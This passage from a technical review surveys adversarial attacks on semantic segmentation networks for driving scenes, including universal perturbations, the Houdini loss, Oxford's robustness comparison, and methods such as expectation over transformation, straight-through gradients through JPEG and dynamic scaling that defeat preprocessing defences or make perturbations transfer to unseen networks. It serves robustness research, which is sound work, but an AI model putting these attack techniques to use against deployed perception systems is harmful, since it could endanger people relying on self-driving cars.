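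Tiling the pattern helps prevent overfitting. A pattern for a 1024 × 512 image has about 1.57 million free values, enough to overfit the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. The researchers computed a 512 × 512 tile and repeated it side by side, which halves the number of free values and forces the tile to work in both positions. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but damaged more of the background segmentation. On the training images, the pattern hid nearly all pedestrian pixels at every tile size, so the 8% it failed to hide on validation images were due to imperfect generalisation, not a lack of strength. The fixed-scene pattern needed no tiles. With it, predictions matched the target at 92.7% of pixels on the training images and 91.0% on new ones, probably because it had more training images and a single consistent target.

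The attack that hid pedestrians kept 86% of the background but changed the other 14% or so, which is some 70,000 labels in an image with few people. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting maps look patchy and would probably make a careful human observer suspicious. Perturbations computed for individual images hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly.

Finally, they added the unmodified Cityscapes patterns to images from CamVid, a different collection of driving footage. The fixed-scene pattern made 78% of pixels match the target. The other pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background. The test used the same FCN-8s network, so it doesn't show whether the patterns work on other networks. The results suggest that an attacker with the network's weights doesn't need images from the same camera or cities.

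### Attacking the score itself

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, started from a mismatch between what attackers want and what they optimise. An attacker who wants to lower the mIoU cannot follow its gradient. The mIoU depends on counts of pixels, and a count stays the same while a pixel's probabilities shift, then jumps when its label changes. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually raise the cross-entropy and hope that the mIoU falls with it. The same problem exists in speech recognition, where the measure of interest is the share of wrong words, and Houdini is a general replacement loss for such cases:

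H = P(g(y) − g(ŷ) < γ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct label map, ŷ is the predicted one, g is the score the network assigns to a map, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The task loss ℓ measures the error the attacker cares about, which for segmentation could be 1 − mIoU.

The probability that multiplies the task loss grows as the predicted map's score rises relative to the correct map's. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.84 when the predicted map is ahead by 1, and 0.999 when it is ahead by 3. H is therefore never larger than the task loss and approaches it as the gap grows, whereas cross-entropy is not related to the mIoU in this way.

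The gradient is simple. With δ = g(y) − g(ŷ), the slope of H is

+0.4 · e^(−δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) with respect to g(ŷ)

and the same with a minus sign with respect to g(y). The attack raises the score of the wrong map and lowers that of the correct one. The task loss enters only as a number that the attacker obtains by counting pixels, so nobody has to differentiate it. The exponential factor is 1 when the scores are level and 0.01 when they are 3 apart, which concentrates the attack on close decisions. If the network labels the clean image perfectly, ℓ is zero and there is no gradient, so the attacker begins with some other map in place of ŷ, such as the one with the second-highest score.

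The formula may also limit the metric's influence on the attack. If g is one score for the whole map, the exponential factor and the task loss multiply the entire gradient by the same number. A step that uses only the gradient's signs, or rescales the gradient to a fixed length, cancels this number, so the metric affects the direction of the step only through the choice of ŷ. Cisse and colleagues used a step of fixed length in their tests on human pose estimation, and they describe the segmentation tests as similar.

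Those tests used a dilated-convolution network on Cityscapes and compared Houdini with the ordinary training loss. To halve the mIoU, Houdini needed a root-mean-square change of 0.0026, about 30% less than the 0.0037 needed with the ordinary loss. When both attacks ran until they converged or reached 300 iterations, the changes were 0.0095 for Houdini and 0.0117 for the ordinary loss. In targeted attacks, Houdini again needed a smaller change to halve the mIoU (0.0054 against 0.0074), but by the end of the runs the two were nearly equal (0.0392 against 0.0389). The targets included the label map of a different street and, in one example, the outline of a cartoon minion.

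The reviews that NIPS published with *Houdini* (2017) were lukewarm about this part. One reviewer concluded that Houdini and the ordinary loss performed similarly, and another found a clear advantage in speech recognition but no large difference on the image tasks. In speech recognition, Houdini caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the ordinary loss did at the smallest budget. For segmentation, the evidence suggests that Houdini needs modestly less noise, but it comes from only one network. Rony and colleagues could not include Houdini in their later comparison of attacks because no public code existed.

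### What each attacker needs

All four methods require the network's weights. They differ in what else the attacker must have:

| Attack | Aim | Needed besides the weights | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | People gone, everything else unchanged | The image | For each image |
| DAG | A wrong label on every object pixel | The image and its correct labels | For each image |
| Metzen and colleagues | One fixed scene, or people gone, in any image | A collection of similar images, without labels | Once |
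| Houdini | A low mIoU, or a chosen label map | The image, and its correct labels or the chosen map | For each image |

The need for correct labels is a small obstacle, since the network's own predictions can replace them. The need to have the image in advance is a much bigger one. To attack a camera on a moving car, the attacker would have to intercept each frame, compute a perturbation and insert the result before the network processes it. With the universal pattern, the attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each frame, but still has to intercept the frame and alter it. Metzen and colleagues say that their method requires precise control of the digital image and is not directly an attack in the physical world.

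The attacks that lower mIoU the most are not necessarily the most dangerous. Rony and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks can produce unrealistic label maps that a system could easily filter out. A map with only the pedestrians erased looks like an ordinary quiet street. Yet erasing them all reduces the IoU of just one of the 19 Cityscapes classes to zero, so the mIoU falls by little more than 5 points at most, whereas DAG lowered FCN's mIoU on Pascal VOC by 61 points.

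The published results do not show which method is strongest, because the papers used different networks, datasets, perturbation limits and measures of success. They are even less useful for judging which networks are safest. Fischer and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues each computed their perturbations on a single FCN-8s, Xie and colleagues tried two versions of FCN, and Cisse and colleagues tested one dilated network. Both Bosch papers listed comparing different architectures as an open question.

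## How eight architectures degraded in the 2018 comparison

Arnab and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented this comparison in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and later extended it. They ran the same attacks on eight architectures, including FCN-8s, DeepLab v2 and PSPNet, which appeared above. CRF-RNN is FCN-8s with the CRF built in as extra layers. Dilated-Net, designed by Yu and Koltun, has a VGG front end followed by a "context module" of stacked dilated convolutions. SegNet, which also uses VGG, shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it in stages. E-Net and ICNet are small networks for real-time use.

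The test images were 346 photographs from Pascal VOC and the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The researchers reduced the Cityscapes images to 1024 × 512 pixels because some networks ran out of memory at full size. They tested each network with the four early gradient-sign attacks at eight budgets, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 32, which makes 32 settings per dataset. All attacks were white-box, with a separate perturbation for each image and network.

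The paper plots IoU ratios for two of the four attacks. *Supplementary Material*, by Arnab, Miksik and Torr, lists the mIoU for every setting, for nine network versions on Pascal VOC and six on Cityscapes. Readers can use these tables to recalculate the ratios and check some of the paper's claims.

### The ranking on Pascal VOC

The table shows the mIoU of the nine versions on clean images and under two attacks at ε = 8, with the IoU ratio in brackets:

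| Network (backbone) | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM ll |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet (VGG) | 43.0 | 9.7 (23%) | 5.3 (12%) |
| DeepLab v2 (VGG) | 66.9 | 13.9 (21%) | 6.7 (10%) |
| Dilated-Net, front end only (VGG) | 67.1 | 16.1 (24%) | 5.4 (8%) |
| FCN-8s (VGG) | 68.7 | 19.9 (29%) | 10.4 (15%) |
| FCN-8s (ResNet) | 68.8 | 32.0 (47%) | 18.2 (26%) |
| Dilated-Net, complete (VGG) | 70.4 | 17.2 (24%) | 5.6 (8%) |
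| DeepLab v2 (ResNet) | 73.3 | 27.7 (38%) | 11.3 (15%) |
| DeepLab v2 multiscale (ResNet) | 73.9 | 39.2 (53%) | 15.5 (21%) |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 75.9 | 29.2 (38%) | 11.1 (15%) |

Under FGSM, every ResNet version keeps at least 38% of its mIoU, while the VGG versions keep at most 29%. Under the iterative attack, no network does well, and the gap between the two groups closes at about 15%.

More accurate networks tended to be more robust, but PSPNet, the most accurate on clean images, had the highest mIoU under attack in only two of the 32 settings. The multiscale version of DeepLab v2 came first in 25. Most of its advantage over PSPNet comes from processing the image at three sizes, since the single-scale version did about as well as PSPNet in both columns. The next section explains why that helps.

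FCN-8s with a ResNet backbone scored highest in the remaining five settings, three of which are the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 8, 16 and 32. At these larger budgets, the network that Arnab and colleagues call the most robust therefore came second under the attack they treat as the strongest. PSPNet also scored higher than DeepLab v2 under the one-step least-likely attack from ε = 8 upwards, although Arnab and colleagues write that DeepLab v2 scored higher at every budget. Their claim is true of the other three attacks.

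At the smallest budget, ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced every network's mIoU by at least 9% in relative terms. On Pascal VOC the loss ranged from 9.5% for multiscale DeepLab v2 to 25% for SegNet, and on Cityscapes it ranged from 17% to 26%. The paper states that every attack caused a loss of at least 9%, but its supplement shows that the least-likely attacks lowered multiscale DeepLab v2 only from 73.9% to 71.5%, a loss of about 3%. Rounding to whole colour levels usually removes a perturbation this small, so the result is mainly useful for showing how steeply the loss rises very close to a clean image.

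### Residual connections and model size

FCN-8s gives the fairest comparison of the backbones, because its VGG and ResNet versions are almost equally accurate on clean images (68.7% and 68.8%). They also scored about the same under FGSM at ε = 0.25 (55.7% and 55.9%). The ResNet version did much better at medium budgets, such as ε = 8 (19.9% and 32.0%), but only slightly better at ε = 32 (10.3% and 12.8%). Under the untargeted iterative attack at ε = 8, its advantage was much smaller than under FGSM at the same budget (10.0% and 14.2%).

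A ResNet backbone isn't enough by itself to make a model robust. The same untargeted iterative attack at ε = 8 reduced PSPNet, which uses ResNet, to 7.8%, below FCN-8s with VGG and both versions of Dilated-Net.

Arnab and colleagues attribute the general pattern to residual connections, which E-Net and ICNet also use heavily. They cite supporting work by Cubuk and colleagues, whose automated search for robust image classifiers produced a deeper network with more of these connections. They say it is an open question why the connections would help.

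The two small networks also bear on whether larger models are more robust. E-Net's weights take up 1.5 MB and those of the complete Dilated-Net 512.6 MB, or roughly 0.4 million weights against 130 million. On Cityscapes, the share of mIoU that each kept under FGSM was similar up to ε = 2:

| ε | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net (1.5 MB) | 67% | 58% | 45% | 25% | 11% |
| ICNet (30.1 MB) | 73% | 63% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
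| Dilated-Net (512.6 MB) | 63% | 51% | 42% | 33% | 21% |

At ε = 4 and ε = 8, Dilated-Net kept a larger share of its mIoU than the two small networks did. Under the untargeted iterative attack at ε = 8, however, the small networks kept 11% and 13% of theirs, and Dilated-Net kept 8%. "About as robust" is a reasonable summary of these mixed results, but it describes the share of mIoU kept, not the absolute score. Dilated-Net's absolute mIoU under FGSM was higher than E-Net's at every budget because it started from 62.3% and E-Net from 53.4%.

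The test conditions also favoured E-Net a little. Its developers had trained it on half-size images, the size used in this test, whereas the other networks were trained on crops of full-size images. At the smaller size, Dilated-Net lost about 6 points of clean mIoU and ICNet lost almost 11.

The result conflicts only partly with two earlier studies of image classifiers, although Arnab and colleagues present it as contrary to both. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of one design, mainly by adding filters, and found that the larger versions resisted one-step attacks better even without special training. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in one classifier by factors from 0.5 to 2. Among their normally trained models, a medium size was the most robust. Robustness kept increasing with size only in models trained on attacked images.

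Neither study compared different designs, so both can be right about widening a network even though E-Net matches a much larger network of another kind. However, the Oxford results rule out using the number of weights to predict which of two unrelated networks is safer. This matters for cars and robots, which often have to run small networks.

The two versions of Dilated-Net allow a nearly controlled comparison, because one is the front end alone and the other adds the context module. On Cityscapes the module raised clean mIoU from 59.0% to 62.3%. Under FGSM at ε = 8 both versions scored 13.3%, so the complete network has a lower ratio of adversarial to clean mIoU only because its clean score was higher. Under the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 4, however, the module lowered mIoU from 10.5% to 8.8% on Cityscapes and from 10.8% to 9.2% on Pascal VOC.

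### The odd result on Cityscapes

On Pascal VOC, FGSM levelled off as the budget grew, much as it does on ImageNet. PSPNet scored 33.8% at ε = 4 and still had 21.2% at ε = 32, which is 27.9% of its clean mIoU. On Cityscapes it fell from 36.3% at ε = 4 to 16.0% at ε = 8, 2.8% at ε = 16 and 1.9% at ε = 32, or about 2.5% of its clean score. One step had also become more damaging than many, which should not happen if iteration makes an attack stronger. These are the mIoU scores of all six networks at ε = 32:

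| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM ll | Iterative FGSM | Iterative FGSM ll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Net | 53.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ICNet | 56.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| FCN-8s (VGG) | 62.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Dilated-Net, front end only | 59.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Dilated-Net, complete | 62.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| PSPNet | 74.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

All of these scores are below the roughly 10% that a fixed label map gets without using the image. A network that gave every pixel the same label would score zero on 18 of the 19 classes, and its IoU on the remaining class would equal that class's share of the pixels. If that class covered 36% of the pixels, the mIoU would be 1.9%. PSPNet's score is therefore consistent with labelling nearly every pixel as one common class, although the tables don't show whether it did.

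Arnab and colleagues suspect that training on Cityscapes produces weights that are more vulnerable to one-step attacks, because its images vary less than those of Pascal VOC and many of its classes are shapeless regions such as road and sky. They did not test this, but the tables in their supplement allow a partial test of several other ideas. The conclusions below are inferences from those tables.

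The paper's main plots compare untargeted FGSM with an iterative attack that aims at the least likely class, so the difference might come from the target rather than the number of steps. For PSPNet, the target accounts for 4.5 of the 6.9 points between the two attacks. But when both attacks have the same goal, the single-step version is still stronger at ε = 32 on five of the six networks for the untargeted pair (all but FCN-8s) and on all six for the least-likely pair. At ε = 16, the untargeted single-step attack is stronger only on ICNet and PSPNet, so the single-step advantage is mostly confined to the largest budget.

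At ε = 32, the iterative attack's 36 steps left almost no room for corrections. It wasn't the best possible attack on Cityscapes, because the FGSM image was also within the budget and did more damage. But with the same 36 steps on Pascal VOC, the untargeted iterative attack reduced PSPNet's score to 2.8%, while FGSM reduced it only to 21.2%. The iterative attack left PSPNet with 4% of its clean score on Pascal VOC and 6% on Cityscapes, so it worked about equally well on both. The unusual result is FGSM's strength on Cityscapes, which a shortage of steps in the iterative attack can't explain.

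The scores also don't measure the loss, so the iterative attack may have reached a higher loss than FGSM and still left a higher mIoU.

Most of the Cityscapes networks were tested on smaller images than they were trained on, which might have made them more vulnerable to attack. But E-Net was trained at the smaller size, and FGSM still reduced its score to 1.4%.

FGSM changes almost every colour value by the full ε. In an iterative attack, many values reverse direction along the way and end up closer to where they started, so at ε = 32 the FGSM image is noisier. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, its accuracy levelled off and then fell to almost zero between ε = 32 and ε = 128. They attributed this fall to noise so heavy that even people could no longer recognise the image. PSPNet's scores on Cityscapes follow a similar curve, but start to collapse between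 ε = 4 and ε = 8.

Networks trained on Cityscapes tolerate noise badly. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, added random Gaussian noise to the validation images and averaged the results over the three mildest of five strengths. PSPNet fell from 78.8% to 11.0%, ICNet from 65.9% to 8.4%, FCN-8s from 66.7% to 6.7% and Dilated-Net from 68.6% to 15.6%. They used full-size images and a different scale of noise strength, so the figures don't correspond to any particular ε.

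The Cityscapes results also suggest that the size of the perturbation causes most of the damage and its direction matters little. FGSM and FGSM ll have different goals, yet at ε = 32 their results differ by no more than 0.1 points for any network. On Pascal VOC they differ by up to 8 points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because scores this close to zero have little room to differ and the two gradients may point in similar directions anyway. Adding or subtracting 32 levels at random would settle the question, much as Xie and colleagues used shuffled perturbations as a control, but the supplement contains no such test.

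Noise seems the most likely main cause, but it doesn't explain why the Pascal VOC networks degraded less. For PSPNet, part of the difference may come from training. The researchers used the public PSPNet model for Cityscapes but had to train their own for Pascal VOC, one image at a time, with the normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its features) fixed at values from ImageNet. They used public Dilated-Net models for both datasets, and the difference was smaller but still clear, with about 3% of clean mIoU left on Cityscapes and 13% on Pascal VOC. The large background class may explain some of this difference, since it alone can add up to 4.8 points to a Pascal VOC score.

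At ε = 4, PSPNet kept 49% of its mIoU on Cityscapes and 45% on Pascal VOC under FGSM, and the untargeted iterative attack was stronger than FGSM on all six Cityscapes networks.

### The advice on safety-critical use

Arnab and colleagues conclude that developers of safety-critical applications should for now prefer networks such as DeepLab v2, which combines a ResNet backbone with multiscale processing. More generally, they advise choosing the most robust of several similarly accurate models and testing each one with a variety of attacks before using it.

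The general advice is sound, but the evidence for DeepLab v2 is weaker than it seems. The researchers did not run DeepLab v2 on Cityscapes, so a recommendation that would matter most for driving is based on 346 photographs from Flickr. PSPNet was usually the most robust of the six networks they tested on the Cityscapes street scenes. A ranking from one dataset may not hold on the other. In Kamann and Rother's tests, dilated convolutions helped against blur on Cityscapes but not on Pascal VOC.

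A real attacker would also choose whichever attack works best on each network. At ε = 8 on Pascal VOC, the lowest of the four mIoU scores is 15.5% for multiscale DeepLab v2, 14.2% for FCN-8s with ResNet, 11.3% for single-scale DeepLab v2, 10.0% for FCN-8s with VGG and 7.8% for PSPNet. Even 15.5% is too low for a self-driving car to use. Multiscale DeepLab v2 is still first, but its lead over FCN-8s is 1.3 points, down from 7.2 under FGSM, and PSPNet falls behind FCN-8s with VGG. With one trained copy of each network and a few hundred images, a gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

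Even these lowest scores are probably too high. All four attacks use the plain average cross-entropy, and none takes more than 36 steps. A high score can therefore mean that a network is robust or merely that its gradient is a poor guide for this kind of attack, as the next section describes for CRF-RNN. The study showed that every network it tested was vulnerable, but it can't establish that a network is safe, and later researchers found much lower scores with stronger attacks.

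The design also makes it hard to identify causes. ResNet-101 differs from VGG-16 in having residual connections, but it also has about six times as many layers and normalises its features, and the ResNet version of FCN-8s has less than a third as many weights as the VGG version. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the results. Kamann and Rother make the same objection to comparing whole architectures, so they changed one component at a time and retrained the network after each change. In one version of DeepLabv3+, a successor to DeepLab v2, replacing the backbone's dilated convolutions with ordinary ones lowered clean mIoU only from 78.6% to 77.9%, but lowered mIoU under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.7%. Their experiments cover noise, blur and weather, not adversarial attacks. An equivalent test for residual connections would be to train the same network with and without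 them and attack both versions.

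## Whether an attack survives a change of scale, preprocessing or network

In most of the tests so far, the attacked image went straight into the network the attacker had used to compute the perturbation. A real system may shrink or compress the image first, or run a network the attacker has never seen. Arnab and colleagues tested several such changes one at a time, mostly with the network's weights fixed. These experiments are therefore better evidence about causes than their comparison of whole architectures.

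### Scale

The multiscale version of DeepLab v2, usually the most robust network in their Pascal VOC comparison, has one branch each for the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation computed at one size loses its effect at another, because resizing an image changes the numbers that a convolutional network computes in every layer. They ran the three branches as separate networks, computed perturbations on each, and tried every perturbation on every branch. The table shows the percentage of clean mIoU that each version kept under the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 8:

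| Version attacked | Computed at 50% | Computed at 75% | Computed at 100% | Computed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A perturbation computed at half size has no effect at full size, and one computed at full size has very little effect at half size. FGSM perturbations transfer somewhat better. For example, the one computed at 75% of full size leaves the full-size network with 57.9% of its original mIoU.

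As the last column shows, a perturbation computed on all three sizes together harms each branch almost as much as one made for that branch alone. Multiscale processing therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't account for it. Against attacks that target it directly, the multiscale network is much more robust than the single-scale version only under FGSM (53.1% against 37.7%).

The way the network combines its branches probably explains part of the difference. Because it keeps only the highest score, the gradient passes only through the branch that supplied that score. After one large step, another branch may supply the highest score, and FGSM takes no second step to correct for this. When Arnab and colleagues averaged the branches instead, the network kept 16.7% under the iterative least-likely attack, barely more than the single-scale version. Perturbations computed on this averaged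 network also cut the full-size branch to 9.6%, while the direct attack cut it only to 15.5%, so the direct attack had not found the worst perturbation within the budget.

Running a network at several image sizes can make it more robust even if it was trained at only one. FCN-8s was trained at one size, but running it at three raised the share of its score that it kept from 28.9% to 47.8% under FGSM and from 15.3% to 20.0% under the iterative attack. Other researchers had proposed randomly resizing each image as a defence for classifiers, but attacks that took the resizing into account later defeated it.

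In later results, the advantage is even smaller. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, computed untargeted perturbations on a PSPNet at full size only. The network's mIoU was 2.2% at full size and 64.0% at half size, as the table above would suggest, but only 6.5% when it combined several sizes. The corresponding figure for FCN-8s was 1.1%. In the Oxford test, a full-size perturbation had left the multiscale network with 91.9% of its score. One possible reason for the difference is that a strong untargeted attack makes the network so confident in the wrong labels at full size that they outweigh the correct labels at the other sizes.

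### Preprocessing

Arnab and colleagues then put four other transformations in front of the multiscale DeepLab v2, each with a strength drawn at random for every image:

- JPEG compression, at a quality setting between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur, with a bandwidth between 0 and 2
- colour jitter, which shifts each pixel by up to 30 units in a colour space based on hue, saturation and brightness
- conversion to greyscale, with random weights for red, green and blue

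None of these moves anything in the image, so the label map needs no correction. They changed clean mIoU by about 2% at most. The next table gives absolute mIoU, not the share of the clean score kept, for the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 8. The clean mIoU is 73.9%.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker prepared for it | Lowest of the five attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – | 11.6 |
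| JPEG | 47.7 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Colour jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

JPEG compression triples the score when the attacker doesn't know it is being used. Arnab and colleagues think this happens because any transformation that changes what the network computes will disturb a perturbation made without it. Earlier work on classifiers had credited a special property of JPEG, which supposedly moves an attacked image back towards the set of natural images. Arnab and colleagues disagree because colour jitter also helps, and it doesn't move images towards that set.

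The prepared attacker has two obstacles to overcome. The first is randomness, since nobody knows in advance which quality setting the system will draw. The attacker therefore draws several transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each one, and follows the average:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign((1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(Tₖ(xₜ), z))}

Here T₁ to T_K are the random transformations, z is the least likely label map, and K was 10 in these tests. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It resembles the update for a universal perturbation, but averages over versions of one image instead of over many images. Slopes that point in opposite directions for different quality settings tend to cancel, leaving an update that works for most settings. The method takes ten times as much computation.

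The second obstacle is that JPEG has no useful gradient. The format describes small blocks of the image by numbers and rounds them. Rounding turns every value between 102.5 and 103.5 into 103, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the slope is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so a single zero makes the gradient zero for everything before it. The attacker can avoid this with the straight-through estimator, which performs the real compression on the forward pass but treats the output as equal to the input on the backward pass. The slope is then 1, so the gradient at the compressed image serves as the gradient at the original. This gradient is inexact but useful, because the two images are nearly the same.

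Using both techniques lowers JPEG's figure from 47.7% to 19.7%. Arnab and colleagues connect this to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender who ignored this principle would report the figures in the table's first column.

If a defender keeps the choice of transformation secret, a wrong guess can greatly weaken the attack, but the attacker can also choose a safe guess. Perturbations prepared for JPEG left an mIoU of 50.0% when the system converted images to greyscale instead, about twice the 25.2% left by an attack that assumed no preprocessing. Perturbations prepared for greyscale, however, held the score to 24.4% or less in all five rows of the table. Those prepared for colour jitter did more damage through JPEG than those prepared for JPEG itself (17.2% against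 19.7%), possibly because the straight-through gradient is only approximate. The study left open why some transformations yield such broadly useful perturbations.

These experiments also bear on printed attacks, which a camera sees at changing distances and in changing light.

### A CRF that hides the gradient

Adversarial perturbations usually resemble fine-grained noise, so a conditional random field (CRF) might also be expected to defend against them by smoothing away the damage. CRF-RNN resisted both single-step and iterative untargeted attacks markedly better than FCN-8s, the same network without the CRF.

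Arnab and colleagues varied the distance and the range of colours over which the CRF smooths. Heavier smoothing did not bring more robustness, so smoothing was not the cause. Robustness was instead associated with confidence. The average probability of the predicted class is 95.2% for FCN-8s and 99.1% for CRF-RNN.

Pixels that the network labels confidently add little to the gradient. When the attack uses the network's own prediction as the label, the loss gradient with respect to the predicted class's score averages 0.048 in magnitude for FCN-8s and 0.009 for CRF-RNN, about a fifth as large. Arnab and colleagues conclude that the smaller gradient makes the attack less effective. Size alone can't fully explain this, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, and shrinking every pixel's contribution equally wouldn't change them. The shrinkage must be uneven, so that a few uncertain pixels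 decide most of the signs, and some gradients may become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust only because its gradient tells the attacker little. An earlier defence for classifiers, defensive distillation, had worked in a similar way by making the network more confident, and stronger attacks broke it. Two tests exposed the masking in CRF-RNN:

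1. The researchers computed FGSM perturbations on plain FCN-8s and showed them to CRF-RNN. They did more damage than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so this result is a reliable warning sign.
2. They aimed at the least likely class instead of away from the predicted one. That class has a probability near zero, so the slope on its score is close to −1 and the gradient is strong again. Under these attacks CRF-RNN was no more robust than FCN-8s.

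(One sentence in the paper's discussion denies that CRFs help against *untargeted* attacks. Its own results show that the word should be "targeted".)

DeepLab v2, which applies its CRF as a separate step after the network, behaved the same way, so training the CRF together with the network makes no difference. The CRF still helps on clean images, where it raised the multiscale version's mIoU from 73.9% to 74.9%.

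### Early transfers between networks

A perturbation that works on a network the attacker has never seen would be a greater threat than any of these. In 2017 Xie and colleagues tested this for DAG, their attack that tries to mislabel every object. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC:

| Perturbation computed on | FCN (AlexNet) | FCN (VGG-16) | FCN (VGG-16), more training images | DeepLab (VGG-16) | DeepLab (ResNet-101) |
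|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN (AlexNet) | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN (VGG-16) | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of both | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

Perturbations transfer well to a second copy of the same architecture, moderately to a different architecture with the same backbone, and hardly at all to a network with a different backbone. The backbone seems to matter more than the task. On a smaller set of images, perturbations from an object detector built on VGG-16 lowered the VGG-16 segmentation network's score from 54.87% to 43.06%, while those from the AlexNet segmentation network lowered it only to 54.08%.

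Xie and colleagues suggest that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, meaning that each leaves the other network's output almost unchanged. Adding two perturbations should then fool both networks, and it does. They recommend such sums for attacking unknown networks, but the gain for segmentation is small. The sum lowers the score of the ResNet-101 version of DeepLab by only 0.7 points more than the VGG-16 perturbation alone does. The evidence is better for object detection, where the sum of four perturbations cut an unseen detector's score from 80.20% to 64.52% on 110 images.

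DAG is a weak test of transfer, however, because it stops as soon as it fools the network it is computed on, after an average change of less than one colour level. Arnab and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels. The VGG version of FCN-8s kept 65.8% of its mIoU under FGSM perturbations computed on the ResNet version of DeepLab v2, and 84.9% under perturbations from the iterative least-likely attack. The iterative attack is much stronger on the network it is computed on, but it transfers less well because it overfits to that network. Computing it at three image sizes reduced the 84.9% only to 78.5%.

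In an early test, Metzen and colleagues took universal noise that makes FCN-8s output one fixed street scene and added it to images for a PSPNet. The PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the noise did not make the PSPNet output the target scene. Its output overlapped with the target at only 9.5% mIoU, about what a fixed label map that ignores the image scores on Cityscapes.

Even the first half of that result needs a control, because Kamann and Rother found that ordinary Gaussian noise can do similar damage to a PSPNet on Cityscapes. Some of the damage may therefore come from the presence of noise and not from any structure specific to the pattern trained on FCN-8s. Adding a shuffled version of the pattern would have separated the two effects.

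Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, also found that universal noise transfers well between driving-scene networks, at a larger budget of about 13 levels. They compared closely related networks, including mixtures in which a small gate network weighs the outputs of a city specialist and a motorway specialist. Noise computed on the motorway specialist was the weakest. Mixtures with an extra convolution after the weighted sum withstood noise computed on other networks better than those without it.

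### Making perturbations less specific

Gu and colleagues challenged the view, generally accepted by 2021, that segmentation attacks transfer poorly. They first examined how the number of iterations affects transfer. On image classifiers, a perturbation transfers better over the first few iterations and then worse, because it begins to exploit peculiarities of the network it is computed on. They call this overfitting, by analogy with training. For segmentation, they found that overfitting depends on the backbone. It began after about 5 iterations with ResNet, but they saw no sign of it with VGG-16 even after 10,000.

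Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every iteration. It amounts to expectation over transformation with a single sample per step, spread over 1,000 steps. Since networks recognise objects at different scales, a perturbation that works at many sizes should suit more of them. These are some of the results on Pascal VOC, in mIoU, with a budget of just under 8 levels:

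| From → to | Clean | Fixed size | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s (VGG-16) → DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 31.95 | 9.69 |
| FCN-8s (VGG-16) → PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → FCN-8s (VGG-16) | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → DeepLabv3 (ResNet-101) | 80.55 | 38.98 | 18.57 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 |

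The fixed-size column already overstates how well the older method would work in practice, because Gu and colleagues chose the number of iterations that transferred best, which a real attacker could not know. With dynamic scaling, more iterations only improved transfer, so the number did not need tuning. Transfer was much weaker against networks trained on attacked images. The best perturbations lowered the score of one such PSPNet from 73.46% to 64.41%.

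Later, *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) adapted techniques from image classification, and *TranSegPGD* (2023) varied the step size to make the perturbations more diverse. In *FSPGD* (2025), Park, Park and Shin attacked the features in one of the network's middle layers instead of the network's output. They argue that late layers are too specific to one network and that early layers capture only simple textures.

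Their attack has two aims, both expressed through cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first is to make the features at each position differ from those of the clean image. The second concerns pairs of positions that resemble each other in the clean image (a similarity above 0.5), such as two cars in different parts of a street, and tries to make them differ from each other. At step t of T the loss is

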